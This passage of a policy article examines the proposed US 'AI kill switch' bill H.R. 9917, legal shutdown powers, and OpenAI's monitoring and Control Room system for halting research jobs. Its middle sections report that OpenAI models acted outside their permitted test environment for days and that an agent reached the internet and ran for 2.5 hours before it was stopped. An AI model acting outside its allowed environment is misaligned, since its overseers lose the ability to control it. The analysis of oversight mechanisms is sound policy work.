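When updating the definitions, the secretary must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". A future secretary could use this clause to cover companies that host open models, even if they earn less than $500 million. That would give the government some control over the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. The secretary could also try to cover developers that publish weights, but they can't recall their files, so a duty to be able to stop every copy would in effect forbid them to publish. Alternatively, the secretary could exempt open models on the ground that their developers can't comply. Somebody would probably challenge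 any of these choices in court.

Lieu seems mainly concerned with hosted systems. In an August interview, he said the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### Powers that governments already have

The US government didn't need the bill to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check the nationality of so many users, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The government also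 didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

Lieu makes a similar complaint, that officials had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would give them more choices, but it might not have helped them in June. He says the government acted because it thought the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, but the bill's emergency power requires an incident that has already happened. Officials could have used the bill only by arguing that someone getting around the safeguards was itself a loss of control.

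Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model costing more than $100 million, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discusses the bill. The shutdown had to include training, which H.R. 9917 doesn't mention. It applied only to copies under the developer's control, so developers would not have had to promise a shutdown they couldn't carry out. Adding the same limit to H.R. 9917 would settle what the bill requires for closed networks.

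The European Union's AI Act gives regulators wider grounds for action. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission doesn't have to wait for an accident. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a system in a sensitive area such as hiring must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must come to a halt "in a safe state", because an abrupt stop can itself be dangerous.

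### How fast a laboratory can stop its own models

AI companies can already stop their own models much faster than any of these legal processes would. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes how the company monitors its most capable models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing in this system. If the alert suggests a serious security breach and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

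The pause itself is quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the inference software checks whether it still has permission.
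3. The software finds the mark and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary record of earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on Control Room. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal for chips works on the same principle, but OpenAI has built its version in software on machines it controls.

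Refusing everything after a fault makes sense for research, where a false stop wastes time and computing, but it would be a bad choice for ChatGPT because one fault in the control system would take the whole service down. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's announcement, as 凤凰网 reports it, the company's public services run on a more centralised system with its own means of taking models offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, likewise treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages.

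Even for research jobs, the switch is a small part of the time it takes to stop a model:

time a model runs after going wrong = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Under OpenAI's rules, a serious alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff, who could take another 30 to decide. The switch's 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. An agent that acts once every five seconds would take about 720 actions in that hour and seven more while the switch worked. If nobody notices the problem, the switch makes no difference.

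### Noticing that something is wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI's models acted outside their permitted test environment, on the company's own servers, for days before OpenAI noticed. The company had the right and the technical means to stop them, but nobody knew they needed to be stopped. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered all training and testing with tools. The August rules require monitoring for all such work with OpenAI's more capable models.

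The usefulness of a switch therefore depends on the monitoring behind it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. That was much better than a delay of days, but more than 250 times as long as Control Room now takes to stop a job.

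Monitoring requires extra computing and produces false alarms. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, so a company running models on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more to monitor them. Suppose that company runs 100,000 jobs a day, one of them dangerous, and its detector wrongly flags one harmless job in a thousand. It would get about 100 false alarms a day. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web (2026). With this detector, an automatic system would stop all of those harmless jobs along with the dangerous one. A laboratory could tolerate this, but customers would not accept losing their service that often.

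H.R. 9917 does not require companies to monitor their models. They must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a company that looks less carefully would have less to report. The bill also might not have applied to the July episode, even after OpenAI discovered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the episode began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

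Officials outside a laboratory know even less about what happens inside it. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for information about its incidents, and The Next Web reports that the company did not send him its logs. H.R. 9917 would let the secretary subpoena such records, but someone would first have to suspect a problem. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could do more to warn officials in time.

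### Objections to a legal switch

In October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained dangerously unclear who would decide to issue a shutdown order, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 gives the decision to the homeland security secretary, but this may worry critics more than it reassures them. The loss-of-control definition is loose enough to serve as a pretext, and a federal court had already found that the same administration punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

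The bill's protections against wrongful use are a report to Congress, the right to ask the secretary to reconsider and the right to go to court, all of which come after the system is off. A time limit would be a stronger protection. For example, every order could lapse after a week unless a judge renewed it. The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that people want the switch to exist, but not that they would trust a particular official to use it.

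Whoever decides may also have to act before the facts are clear, as Nitzberg told Hall. A simple rule is to stop the system if the harm a stop would probably prevent is greater than its cost:

chance that the danger is real × damage prevented > cost of stopping

Suppose a day's shutdown would cost a service and its users $50 million, and the suspected attack would do $1 billion of damage. Stopping the service is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the danger is real. If slowing the service would prevent the attack just as well for $5 million, slowing it is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5%. Milder steps let officials act earlier, on weaker evidence, which is a good reason to make them a firm part of the rules.

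Stopping a model becomes more disruptive as more work depends on it. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise notes can go back to writing the summaries itself for a few days. A company whose agents handle all its invoices may no longer have enough staff to process them by hand. Under H.R. 9917, the secretary is to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and moving customers to an earlier version would reduce the disruption. The June order affected only Anthropic's two newest models, so customers could switch to older ones, though a fallback works only if the customer has tested it.

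*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, objects to the idea on security grounds. Like an off switch in a chip, a company's shutdown controls would attract hackers and hostile governments, and someone who stole access to them could cut off millions of people. The bill would add little to this danger for hosted models, because the companies already have such controls and the government would send them an order rather than operate a switch itself. The objection is much stronger for closed networks, where a remote switch would create the outside access that the customer built the network to avoid.

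Companies also have weak incentives to stop their own products, as Vermeer has argued. The bill's fines would help, though less with the biggest companies. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model would make about $1.4 million a day, so each day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. A company that earned $50 billion would make $137 million a day and could lose 15% of that. It might still obey to avoid a court order or a public scandal. The fines would not give a company a reason to stop a system before the government asks.

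Some experts object to the word "switch." Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that he would call it "an ecosystem of actions" for stopping, isolating or safely degrading a system. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks "switch" is too simple a term for so many connected technologies. Lieu defends the term by pointing to factories, subways, jet skis and the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely if someone steals it. The iPhone still takes instructions from Apple's servers, so it is a good comparison for a hosted model but a poor one for a downloaded model, which takes no instructions from its developer.

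Kahana mainly advises companies to settle their policies before anything goes wrong. Companies without the right policies, he says, "have no prayer in a kill switch system." A company would need to decide who may order a stop outside working hours, what evidence that person needs, which customers to warn first and what will replace the model while it is off.
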